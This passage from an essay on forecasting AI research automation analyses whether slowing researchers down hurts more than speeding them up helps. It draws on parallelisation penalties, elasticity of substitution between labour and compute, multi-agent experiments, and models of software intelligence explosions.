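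As researchers slow down, the chain of dependent tasks with the most human work becomes the longest, and any further slowdown lengthens the project. As they speed up, the chain with the most waiting becomes the longest, and saving more time on other chains doesn't shorten the project. Large projects have many chains, so at least one is more likely to consist mostly of waiting.

How much this matters depends on how much of the research can be done in parallel. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which considers when a crash programme could build human-level AI, points out that a field with several promising approaches can use a lot of money, because separate teams can pursue them at the same time. Money helps less when researchers have to solve problems in a fixed order, or when one problem inherently takes a long time, such as training a robot in the physical world.

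### Shorter runs, better tests and several at once

A team that has become ten times faster would probably not keep running six-day tests. If it stopped each test after two days, it could run three times as many, which would be worthwhile if it learned more than a third as much from each. The slower team could run longer or more elaborate tests during the 40 days it needs to prepare the next one. Both changes would reduce the asymmetry. Shortening tests has limits, though. Under the batch-size rule, cutting an experiment's data a hundredfold reduces the minimum number of steps only about elevenfold, and researchers disagree about how well small experiments predict large ones.

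Faster researchers could also choose their tests better. At ten times human speed, they would have the equivalent of 60 days to think during each six-day run. If this let them skip half of the tests without losing anything important, research would go twice as fast even though each run took just as long. How much they gain depends on how predictable the results are.

The most obvious way to make up for slow experiments is to run several at once. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents on 30 machine-learning competitions, where training and evaluating a model can take hours. On the tasks that need the most compute, an agent that waits for each result can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day. The researchers gave each agent its own chip and let the agents build on one another's solutions. The table shows the agents' average percentile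 rank against human competitors.

| Agents, each with one chip | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Eight agents did about as well in 3 hours as one did in 24, with the same total chip time, so parallel work made up for the shorter time. But after 24 hours, eight agents did no better than four, with twice the compute. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed, and each further point is harder to gain near the top of the rankings. When eight agents worked without sharing anything, they levelled off early and reached only 65.2 after 72 hours, about the same as a single agent.

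Parallel work can also help when an experiment can't run faster than real time. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents, each with its own robot, tried different ways of training the physical robots and copied or merged one another's successful methods. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time it took to find a method that worked.

Running tests in parallel takes many extra runs when the choice of each test depends on the result of the one before. Suppose each test has three possible results, each leading to a different next test. To run two successive tests at the same time, a company has to run the first along with all three versions of the second. This halves the waiting time but takes four runs instead of two. Running ten at the same time would take 29,524 runs instead of ten. A company with spare compute can therefore avoid some of the waiting, but the number of runs soon becomes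 impractical.

### What 50 times as many researchers are worth

Adding researchers runs into different limits from speeding them up. Two people may have the same idea without knowing it, and large teams spend more time dividing up work and explaining results to each other. Forecasters usually represent this parallelisation penalty with an exponent, λ:

effective labour = (number of researchers)^λ

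When the exponent λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers helps as much as doubling their speed, and when λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing. An exponent of 0.4 is a strong penalty, since 50 times as many researchers are worth only about 5 times as much (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8).

Greenblatt and Lifland used an exponent of 0.7 below 4,000 staff and 0.3 above. With these exponents, a fivefold cut in staff slows research about as much as a fiftyfold increase speeds it up. They chose the exponents to illustrate the adjustment and did not estimate them from data.

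The balance between slowdown and speedup is sensitive to the exponent above 4,000 staff. If the exponent stayed at 0.7, 50 times as many researchers would be worth about 15 times as much, but only 1.5 times as much if it fell to 0.1. The overall speedup changes less, because AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster and the penalty does not apply to speed. Ignoring quality, a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights on labour and compute gives a speedup of about 28 in the first case and 9 in the second, compared with a slowdown of about 12. So even if the extra researchers added almost nothing, the speedup would be only moderately smaller than the slowdown, as long as the researchers did not spend most of their time waiting.

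### Estimates of the exponent

Economists have tried to estimate the exponent from the history of research, usually with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research, θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. A and I have usually grown together, so we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, but not either one separately. If technology improves steadily while research effort grows, extra researchers may add little, or they may add a lot while ideas quickly become harder to find.

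*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how severe this problem is for American productivity between 1948 and 2014. Research and productivity were so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data contained about as much information on the two exponents as three independent observations. The paper's best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. That is compatible with zero, where extra researchers add nothing, and with values well above 1, where researchers become more productive as their number grows.

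Other figures also suggest a penalty, but its size varies widely. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, with an average exponent of about 0.2. At that value, 50 times as many researchers would produce only 2.2 times as much. The exponent was higher in studies that measured inputs by labour, and there was some evidence of publication bias. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives what it calls a conservative estimate that 100 times as much research effort over one year would be like speeding up research about 30-fold. This implies an exponent of 0.74, at which 50 times as many researchers would produce 18 times as much.

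Part of the penalty may not apply to AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Ekerdt and Wu, who argued in 2024 that about half of the apparent loss from duplicated work was really a decline in average ability. The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so a growing field has to recruit people who are less suited to it. Copies of an AI researcher are all equally able. If declining ability explained half of the gap between 0.4 and 1, the exponent for identical copies would be 0.7, and 50 times as many copies would produce about 15 times as much research output, instead of about 5 times as much.

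Davidson's model of AI takeoff uses an exponent of 0.7. Lowering it to 0.1 delays full automation by five years under the model's best-guess settings, according to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*. A reply to that post puts the delay at two years under more aggressive settings.

### A ceiling on how much effort a field can use

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers can't always speed up research. An exponent implies that it always does, at least a little. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the team, they won't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several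 times over, and today's tools don't allow them to do all of this at once.

Trammell therefore adds a second limit, "parallelization technology", which covers everything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount of effort this technology can put to use. One example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents. Another would be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the robot factory at once.

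Such a ceiling would make slowdowns and speedups very unequal for any company near it. Suppose a company has 4,000 researchers and could use at most 8,000 with today's methods. Ignoring other penalties, cutting the staff fivefold would reduce effective labour fivefold, but increasing the staff fiftyfold would only double effective labour. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the more important limit. If so, we could learn little from historical data about where the ceiling is.

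The ceiling may rise as technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases for a company whose AI systems do all of its research. Better algorithms let such a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the algorithms further.

- **The ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort.** It never limits progress, and the usual models, which have no ceiling, still apply.
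- **It rises faster than the general level of technology but more slowly than research effort.** Progress still accelerates explosively, but later and more slowly.
- **It rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

These cases mainly concern what happens after automation. The initial speedup depends more on how high the ceiling is when AI researchers take over, and Trammell expects the ceiling to jump at that point. New copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge as the existing ones, and they can share code and experiment records without years of training. A company that could use at most 8,000 human researchers might therefore use far more AI researchers. A forecaster can't learn how large this jump would be by imagining SlowCorp, because SlowCorp and NormalCorp both employ people.

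The jump could also be limited because the copies are so similar. Trammell notes that they share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to think more differently from one another than people do, but Trammell considers their current lack of variety a severe limitation.

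### Testing the ceiling with teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. This would show at what size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how much larger that size can get with better coordination tools. The fixed period matters because any group will slow down as it uses up the easy improvements, and this could look like a parallelisation penalty.

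Past records in the speedrun could provide further evidence. If the improvements work equally well in any order, separate teams could have found them at the same time. If later improvements work only in combination with earlier ones, somebody probably had to find them in sequence. Estimating the human effort behind each record is harder. METR warned in July 2026 that comparing AI contributions to such problems with human effort is difficult, and that people tend to report the successes.

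Researchers have already run small versions of Trammell's experiment. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel on the same total budget, across four tasks. A parallelisation penalty should have made the four agents do worse, because each had only a quarter of the budget. They did 10 to 21 per cent better on three tasks and equally well on the fourth, training a small language model. So there was no sign of a penalty in going from one agent to four.

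The result may be due as much to the single agent's weakness as to the advantages of parallel work. As its record of past attempts grew, the single agent made smaller and smaller changes, eventually editing only a few lines at a time. The parallel agents mostly slowed down in the same way. On one task, a team of four that continued for 30 more attempts per agent improved its score by only 1.4 per cent. When Tan and colleagues instead erased the agents' memories and restarted them from the best solution so far, the same number of attempts improved the score by 9.2 per cent at lower cost. For agents like these, extra working time is not always worth more than extra workers, contrary to the assumption behind the parallelisation penalty.

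Other experiments suggest that how agents are organised makes a considerable difference. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents that formed separate teams for model design, training schedule and optimisation method needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared ways of organising parallel agents trying to make programs run faster on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that ran in 2 to 28 per cent less time than those of agents working independently. Agents that shared their experience but had no specialised roles also did worse than the specialised group, by 1 to 34 per cent.

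The experiments mostly involve one to eight agents, far fewer than AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers, and their problems have quick, automatic scoring, which much research lacks. A larger test should also vary agents and chips separately. Hambardzumyan and colleagues added a chip with every agent, so their results combine the effects of more researchers and more compute. If a hundred agents on a fixed set of chips did no better than ten, either Trammell's ceiling or a shortage of compute could explain it. Experimenters could find out which by giving the hundred agents ten times as many chips and seeing whether their progress improved.

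## Whether today's mix of researchers and compute is a special case

An AI company that divides its research budget well between staff and chips keeps hiring until another million dollars of salaries would help no more than another million dollars of compute. SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp are both far from this equilibrium. SlowCorp has more chips than its few slow employees can use well, and AutomatedCorp has more research labour than its chips can support. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* lists this imbalance as a possible reason for the slowdown to exceed the speedup.

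The wheat farmer would suffer badly from a drought but gain little from extra water only if the land already had about the right amount. In a desert, every extra litre would help, and on a flooded field the farmer could lose a good deal of water and harvest more. The objection is that AI companies resemble the well-supplied farmer, because they bought staff and chips in the proportions that suited them.

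This would also explain an apparent coincidence. If AI research needed staff and chips in fixed proportions, no sensible company would pay for idle staff or chips, so every company would be at exactly the point where losing researchers would reduce output but adding them wouldn't increase it. Companies have less reason to keep the two in balance when one can partly replace the other. With ρ = −1, if chips became 100 times cheaper relative to staff, a company would buy ten times as much compute per researcher, and the elasticity of output with respect to labour would rise from 0.5 to 0.91.

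Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that any of this makes a big difference, partly because compute has grown so much since AlexNet without either input becoming useless. They also point out that AI companies can't, in practice, pay more to get employees who are much faster or much better. Companies can balance the number of researchers against the number of chips, but they can't choose how fast people think, so a company with the right number of researchers could still gain a great deal if they all thought faster.

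That is a good reply, but it has limits, because faster staff and additional staff both need chip time. If a company already has so many people that another would mostly wait for chips, speeding everyone up would also mostly leave them waiting.

### The slow aliens

In their other reply, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. The aliens' AI researchers are only as good as the median human ones but have about as much compute. The aliens could imagine the same three companies, and for them the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be much like the human step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. An alien sceptic might argue that slower researchers would be a severe handicap but faster ones would barely help. Judging by human companies, the sceptic would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that people who can't tell whether they are in the aliens'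 position should make about the same guess for both steps.

The table uses the CES formula to calculate what the aliens would find, assuming that ρ is −0.2 and that labour and compute have equal elasticities at human companies. It ignores differences in quality.

| | Labour, relative to humans today | Labour's elasticity | Slowdown factor, labour ÷ 50 | Speedup factor, labour × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
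| Slow aliens | 1/50 | 0.69 | 19.7 | 10.3 |
| Humans today | 1 | 0.50 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| After a 50-fold increase | 50 | 0.31 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The aliens' speedup equals the human slowdown because both measure the same step, in opposite directions. But the aliens' own slowdown would be 19.7. In every row the slowdown is about twice the speedup, so a forecaster can expect an asymmetry of this size without believing that humans are in a special position. The asymmetry arises because labour and compute are complements, and the aliens would face it too.

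The argument works better against a forecaster who expects a crippling slowdown and hardly any speedup. With ρ = −1, the human slowdown would be 13 times the speedup (25.5 against 1.96), while the aliens' slowdown would be less than twice their speedup (49 against 25.5). An imbalance as large as the human one arises only where both inputs matter about equally, and that range is narrow if the inputs are strong complements. With ρ = −1, labour's elasticity falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when the ratio of labour to compute rises only 81-fold. The same fall takes a 59,000-fold rise with ρ = −0.4 and a 3.5-billion-fold rise with ρ = −0.2. So with strong complements, a company needs either luck or a well-managed budget to be in that range.

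A forecaster who knew almost nothing about a company's mix of labour and compute would expect slowdowns and speedups to be roughly symmetric. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the ratio of labour to compute is within ten orders of magnitude of the balanced point, in either direction, and considers every order equally likely. Over much of that range, labour's elasticity is close to 1 or close to 0, so slowdowns and speedups are nearly equal. On average, the slowdown from a fiftyfold change would be only about 1.4 times the speedup in ratio terms, whether ρ is −0.2 or −1. But the forecaster could not predict the size of the speedup, which might be anything from almost nothing to nearly fiftyfold.

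Greenblatt and Lifland accept that evidence about one's own position would change the conclusion. They think this evidence would have to come from experiments or a detailed understanding of how AI research works, because the aliens could cite general facts about other industries just as well. They add that anyone who thinks human companies have nearly run out of uses for labour must expect people in a slower world to have seen something different.

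Labour's elasticity would differ. With ρ = −0.2, doubling labour would raise output by 59 per cent at an alien company, by 40 per cent at a human one, and by 23 per cent at a human one whose labour had already increased fiftyfold. An alien who measured the elasticity would know that labour was scarce and that faster researchers would help a lot.

### Estimating the elasticity from a budget

A company's accounts give a rough estimate of the elasticity of output to researchers without any experiment. Suppose a company spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on compute, and the last dollar spent on each adds the same output. One per cent more researchers would cost $0.4 million and one per cent more compute $0.6 million, so the extra researchers must add two-thirds as much output as the extra compute. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the two elasticities add up to 1. The elasticity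 for researchers is then 0.4, the same as their share of the budget.

Cunningham and colleagues rely on the same principle when they measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth rates of staff, experimental compute and AI labour, weighted by spending on each. For the staff share, they cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Ho and Whitfill's guess about AI companies' research spending implies a staff share of 25 to 41 per cent. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives 41 per cent. If the $3 billion that OpenAI spent on training compute also counts as research, the share falls to 15 per cent. Some of it probably should count, since experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, according to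 a later estimate.

One researcher's guess points to a similar elasticity. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the programme might be five times faster with ten times the compute. This implies an average elasticity of about 0.7 for compute. With constant returns to scale, the elasticity for labour would be about 0.3, so staff working ten times slower would only halve the programme's output. In the small poll of AI safety researchers, by contrast, respondents expected ten times the compute to speed up their own work by a factor of just 1.18. The Gemini researcher's work depends more on compute, and the guess may also include the benefit of training larger models.

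For a given elasticity of labour today, a larger slowdown at SlowCorp implies a smaller speedup at AutomatedCorp, the opposite of what the symmetry argument suggests. If quality is left out and Greenblatt and Lifland's adjustments for team size are correct, SlowCorp has about 155 times less effective labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times more. With a constant elasticity of a third, SlowCorp's slowdown factor would be 5.4. For it to reach 10, labour's elasticity has to rise as labour gets scarcer, which requires a ρ of about −0.2, and AutomatedCorp's speedup factor would then be 3.3. If SlowCorp were 20 times slower than NormalCorp, ρ would be about −0.44 and the speedup factor 2.2.

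However, a budget reveals the value of more researchers, not of faster ones. If adding staff involves a parallelisation penalty with exponent λ, the company hires fewer people than it would if each new one were as useful as an equal increase in speed. Labour's share of spending then understates the elasticity of output with respect to speed:

labour's elasticity ÷ compute's elasticity = (spending on staff ÷ spending on compute) ÷ λ

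The next table applies this to a company that spends a third of its research budget on staff. The differences in effective labour are still 155-fold and 160-fold, and SlowCorp is assumed to be ten times slower than NormalCorp.

| λ at today's team size | Labour's elasticity, for speed | ρ | Speedup factor, AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 0.33 | −0.20 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.07 | 6.8 |
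| 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.07 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | +0.16 | 27 |

The slowdown and the speedup are about equal when λ is 0.6. Economists' estimates of λ vary widely around that value, so today's spending shares can't show which effect is larger. The shares do show that Greenblatt and Lifland were right to stress what companies can't buy. If companies could buy speed, a labour share of a third would be good evidence against a tenfold speedup.

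Spending shares may understate labour's elasticity for other reasons. New staff need training and take up managers' time, so a company that doubles its headcount every year may stop hiring while another researcher is still worth much more than the wage. It may also hold some of its chips to serve customers later, or to run automated researchers once they exist. But counting all training compute as research would lower labour's share a good deal. With a share of 15 per cent and a λ of 0.7, labour's elasticity would be only 0.2, and a tenfold slowdown would imply a speedup of about 1.5.

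Companies with automated researchers will be able to produce cleaner evidence. A commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that AI researchers and experiments can use the same chips. Such a company can move chips between the two uses until moving more in either direction wouldn't help, and the final split doesn't depend on wages or chip prices. In the thought experiment, AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run researchers. If a real company settled on a fifth in this way, one per cent more chips for researchers would be worth a quarter as much as one per cent more for experiments.

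### Methods that suit the present ratio

SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and another commenter in the same LessWrong discussion wondered what anyone would do with so many. SlowCorp couldn't use them for the obvious purpose, a training run 100 times larger than usual, because it has no more total compute than NormalCorp, and even a normal run would not finish within its week. Its staff might only be able to try different settings on the largest runs they could manage. The commenter argued that AI companies' methods suit today's ratio of labour to compute, and that no company could change them overnight. Compute has grown enormously since AlexNet, but the field adapted as it grew over several years.

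In a world where researchers had always been that slow, the commenter expected companies to spread training over so many chips that the largest runs finished in a day, and to have automated the search for good settings. They would also have started a year or two earlier on improving models' answers by using more computation when they answer. Such a company, SlowCorp, would still be slower than today's companies, but drastically faster than one that had just lost nearly all of its researchers' time. The commenter could not picture that world well enough to have an intuition about its progress.

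The comment weakens premise 1 of the symmetry argument, that NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp. Some of SlowCorp's trouble comes from having little labour, and AutomatedCorp benefits correspondingly from having plenty. The rest comes from methods that don't suit its mix of researchers and compute. Unsuitable methods wouldn't help AutomatedCorp, and might slow it down until its researchers replaced them. Today's mix is special in this respect because a field develops methods for whatever mix it has. The slow aliens would likewise have methods that suited theirs.

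Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this happens throughout the economy. In Forethought's summary, firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of labour while their capital and methods stay the same, so ρ is low in the short run. Over time, they invent ways of producing that suit the new mix, and ρ rises towards zero. This could explain why a Cobb-Douglas formula describes long-run growth well even though short-run studies find that labour and capital are complements.

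Adaptation raises output only when the mix has changed, so it reduces slowdowns and increases speedups. Suppose ρ is −0.4 with present methods and 0 after full adaptation, and both inputs matter equally today. With present methods, cutting labour fiftyfold slows research by a factor of 14.2, while increasing it fiftyfold speeds research up by a factor of 3.5. After full adaptation, both factors are 7.1.

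A fair comparison would give both companies the same opportunity to adapt, but the thought experiment gives SlowCorp's staff one week and AutomatedCorp's 50 years. On the figures above, someone who imagines SlowCorp before it adapts and assumes symmetry would predict a fourteenfold speedup for AutomatedCorp, twice what it would achieve even after adapting fully. A sceptic who imagines AutomatedCorp using today's methods would underestimate the speedup, expecting only a factor of 3.5.

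How soon the larger speedup arrives depends on how much of the adaptation consists of thinking. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of years. At 50 times human speed, a year of planning and rewriting software would take about a week. But new methods also need testing, and if each trial of a new training method for large models takes a month, faster thinking will not shorten it much. An economy can also build more capital in the long run, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips cannot do.

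In a limiting case that Davidson thinks came from Greenblatt, labour could replace compute completely. An unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate a laboratory's experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would never be practical, but it shows that ρ can't be negative for every possible amount of labour. It reveals little about the effect of a 50-fold or 160-fold increase in labour.

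### One week against one year

People need time to get started. If SlowCorp's staff lose the first two days of their week to reading code, setting up tools and agreeing on a plan, they have five useful days left. NormalCorp's staff lose the same two days from a year and have 363 left. NormalCorp therefore has 73 times as much useful time as SlowCorp, instead of about 50 times. AutomatedCorp, with 50 years, still has about 50 times as much as NormalCorp. With an elasticity of 0.5, SlowCorp's lack of time slows research by a factor of 8.5, and AutomatedCorp's extra time speeds it up by a factor of 7.1.

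Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks, with the same total compute, to compensate for startup time. That would be the right correction if starting up took nearly seven days. If it took two days, the correction would be too large, and NormalCorp would have only 30 times as much useful time as SlowCorp. They also suggest asking how long SlowCorp would need to match NormalCorp, which avoids judging SlowCorp on a single week.

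A year may also be too short for some work that would be possible in 50 years, such as developing a new theory and training a generation of specialists in it. AutomatedCorp would then gain more than 50 times as much time would suggest. Greenblatt and Lifland still expect the week to be the harsher limit, given how people work. They are probably right about a company that starts from nothing, but set-up time is a problem mostly because the comparison looks at one isolated week. A company of slow researchers that had existed for decades would have set up its tools long ago, and would lose time only when it began new projects.

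### How much the best researchers matter

The eight people Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed estimated the gain from median to top staff at about 6x. Forethought takes this as a sign that quality has a very large effect even within the human range.

The survey did not establish where a mixed company such as NormalCorp falls between a company of median researchers and one where everyone is as good as NormalCorp's best. If NormalCorp is already five times as fast as the median company, losing its best people would slow it by a factor of 5, while raising everyone to their level would speed it up by a factor of only 1.2. This could happen if the best people mainly decide what everyone else works on, because a company needs only so many people to do that.

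But quality could also favour the speedup. Perhaps 200 of NormalCorp's 4,000 staff are among the thousand best in the field. Suppose each of them is worth six median employees, everyone else is at the median, and their contributions add up. Replacing the 200 with median people would slow NormalCorp by a factor of 1.25, while bringing the other 3,800 up to the level of the 200 would speed it up by a factor of 4.8.

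A company could test which of these pictures is more accurate by comparing teams that lose their best researcher with teams that gain a second, equally good one. If the loss slowed research much more than the gain sped it up, a few people would be determining how fast research goes, and AutomatedCorp's 200,000 excellent researchers would add less than their quality suggests.

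## Diminishing returns and feedback over time

A speedup factor describes how fast a company works at one moment. If the company kept up that pace for a year, its researchers would use up the easiest improvements first, which would slow it down. If those researchers were AI systems, better algorithms would also let the company run more of them on the same chips, which would speed it up again.

### When ideas get harder to find

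Charles Jones's formula for research can describe both effects. Another way to write it is:

dA/dt = θ A^φ R^λ

A is now algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort, while θ and λ are the same as before. The exponent φ, which equals 1 − β in the earlier version, describes how past progress affects further progress. Constant effort produces constant percentage growth when φ is 1, but when φ is below 1, each percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

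Most evidence puts φ below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports sharp falls in research productivity across the industries, products and firms it covers. In its best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress stayed steady only because the industry kept adding researchers. If density doubled every two years for about 45 years, each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before.

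Faster researchers reach the hard ideas sooner, but whether this means they gain less than slower researchers lose depends on how one measures progress. The calculations below come from solving Jones's equation directly, not from a published paper.

Suppose first that effort stays constant. The time needed to raise efficiency from A₀ to A₁ is then:

t = [A₁^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)] / [(1 − φ) θ R^λ]

Effort appears only in the term R^λ. A company with 50 times the effort therefore reaches every milestone 50^λ times as fast, and a company with a fiftieth of the effort takes 50^λ times as long. With λ = 0.5, 50^λ is about 7.1. A lower φ delays distant milestones by the same proportion for both companies, since they have to find the same ideas.

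Greenblatt and Lifland asked how soon NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output, and guessed about five weeks. If the effects are symmetric, AutomatedCorp would match NormalCorp's year of work in about five weeks, but it would not necessarily make ten times as much progress by the end of the year.

For example, suppose that φ is 0, so that constant effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every month, and that NormalCorp doubles its efficiency in a year. A company working ten times faster would end the year with 11 times the original efficiency, or about 3.5 doublings. One working ten times slower would end it with 1.1 times, or 0.14 doublings. Counted in doublings per year, the slowdown factor is 7.3 and the speedup factor 3.5, even though the fast company reaches any given milestone in a tenth of NormalCorp's time and the slow one takes ten times as long. A forecaster can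 divide an estimate of human working time by the milestone speedup factor of ten, but multiplying last year's growth rate by it will overestimate progress.

### When effort keeps growing

In practice, research effort has not stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues assume that it has been tripling every year at AI companies, with staff and computing power both growing at about that rate. If effort grows by a constant percentage, a company with k times the usual effort has the effort that a normal company will have some years later:

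shift in years = ln k / ln(yearly growth factor of effort)

For a fiftyfold change and yearly tripling, the shift is ln 50/ln 3, or about 3.6 years. In the long run, the faster company's efficiency runs about 3.6 years ahead of the normal path, and the slower company's runs about 3.6 years behind it. Neither φ nor λ affects the size of the shift. The next table shows how long each company takes to reach three milestones, with λ = 0.5.

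| Normal effort | A fiftieth of the effort | 50 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 0.18 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 years | 13.6 years | 6.5 years |

For the ten-year milestone, the delay and the time saved are almost equal, at about 3.5 years each. For the one-year milestone, the faster company gets there 5.6 times sooner, while the slower one takes only 3.3 times as long because it has time to grow along the way.

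The figure of 3.6 years applies when labour is the only research input. If labour and compute have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas formula and both triple every year, 50 times the labour raises effort only 7.1-fold, and the shift is 1.8 years in either direction. If they are mild complements, with ρ = −0.2, the slower company falls 2.1 years behind and the faster one gets 1.4 years ahead. That asymmetry comes entirely from scarce compute, not from ideas getting harder to find.

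### When progress adds researchers

Feedback does break the symmetry. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the simplest derivation. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute that runs them (C) multiplied by their efficiency, so R = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = θ C^λ A^(φ+λ)

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. The same doubling also makes the next proportional gain 2^(1−φ) times harder. If λ is larger than 1 − φ, every doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The equation would stop describing reality before then, but it might fit well across a very large range of capabilities.

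A company of slow human researchers has no matching loop, because slow progress on its algorithms doesn't shrink its staff or make them think even more slowly. The asymmetry is therefore between human and AI researchers, and it would disappear if we compared only AI researchers. An automated company with a fiftieth of the chips for running AI researchers would follow the same accelerating path, but each part would take 50^λ times as long. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp changes the amount of labour, as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp does, but it also replaces human labour with labour that grows as research succeeds.

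How much this matters depends on the period. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after AI takes over all research at a company with fixed compute. Research initially speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. One consideration behind that range is the symmetry argument itself, in a version where a company has a thirtieth of its researchers and they think 30 times more slowly. Whether progress then accelerates depends on a ratio:

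r = λ × (labour's elasticity) / (1 − φ)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It assumes r falls to zero as software approaches its physical limit, which it places between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level.

The table below compares a slowdown and a speedup over one year in Forethought's model. It assumes an initial factor of 8 in each direction, an r of 1.2, a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, and a first doubling of efficiency that takes three months at the normal pace. The product of λ and labour's elasticity is 0.3, an illustrative value.

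| Company | Doublings of efficiency in a year | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff, 8 times slower | 0.5 | 6 times less |
| Human staff at normal speed, no new hires | 3.3 | |
| 8 times faster, workforce stays the same | 11 | 3.4 times more |
| 8 times faster, workforce grows with efficiency | 24 | 7 times more |

Without feedback, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas cuts the gain over the year from 8 to 3.4. Feedback raises it to about 7, slightly more than the slowdown factor, though the two are close only because of the values chosen. With an r of 0.8, the last company would achieve about 15 doublings, five times the normal amount, so feedback can add a good deal of progress even when it is too weak to produce acceleration.

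At the recent rate of four doublings a year, 24 doublings are six years of software progress. Forethought attributes half of AI progress to software, so this would be three years of overall progress. Its simulations give about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' progress in that time. If the symmetry argument overestimates the initial speedup by a factor of two, every later milestone in the simulation takes twice as long.

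### Scarce compute can stop the loop

Forethought assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and compute is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu worked out when growth becomes explosive for other values of σ, assuming that compute is fixed and AI systems can completely replace human researchers.

| σ between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
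| Equal to 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is above 1, labour can eventually substitute for compute, so a growing AI workforce raises research effort almost in proportion. When σ is 1, compute keeps a constant weight α, so a given percentage increase in labour raises research effort by only 1 − α times that percentage. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Near that ceiling, growth can accelerate only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas become easier to find as technology advances. But a fixed number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

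Their estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so they do not settle which condition applies. Values just above and just below 1 also differ less than the sharp division suggests. Progress accelerates at any moment when φ + sλ is above 1, where s is labour's current elasticity. If σ is slightly below 1, progress can therefore accelerate for a time and later stop accelerating.

Acceleration may stop quite early. Suppose r starts at Forethought's median of 1.2, labour and compute start with equal elasticities, and ρ is −0.2. Labour's elasticity then falls as AI labour grows, and acceleration ends once labour has increased about fivefold. If full automation had already increased labour fiftyfold, the elasticity would start at 0.31 and r at about 0.75, so progress would be much faster than before but would slow down from the start. With ρ at −0.05, labour could grow more than 800-fold before acceleration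 ended. Small differences in ρ that hardly change the initial speedup can therefore determine whether it grows or fades.

### Two kinds of improvement

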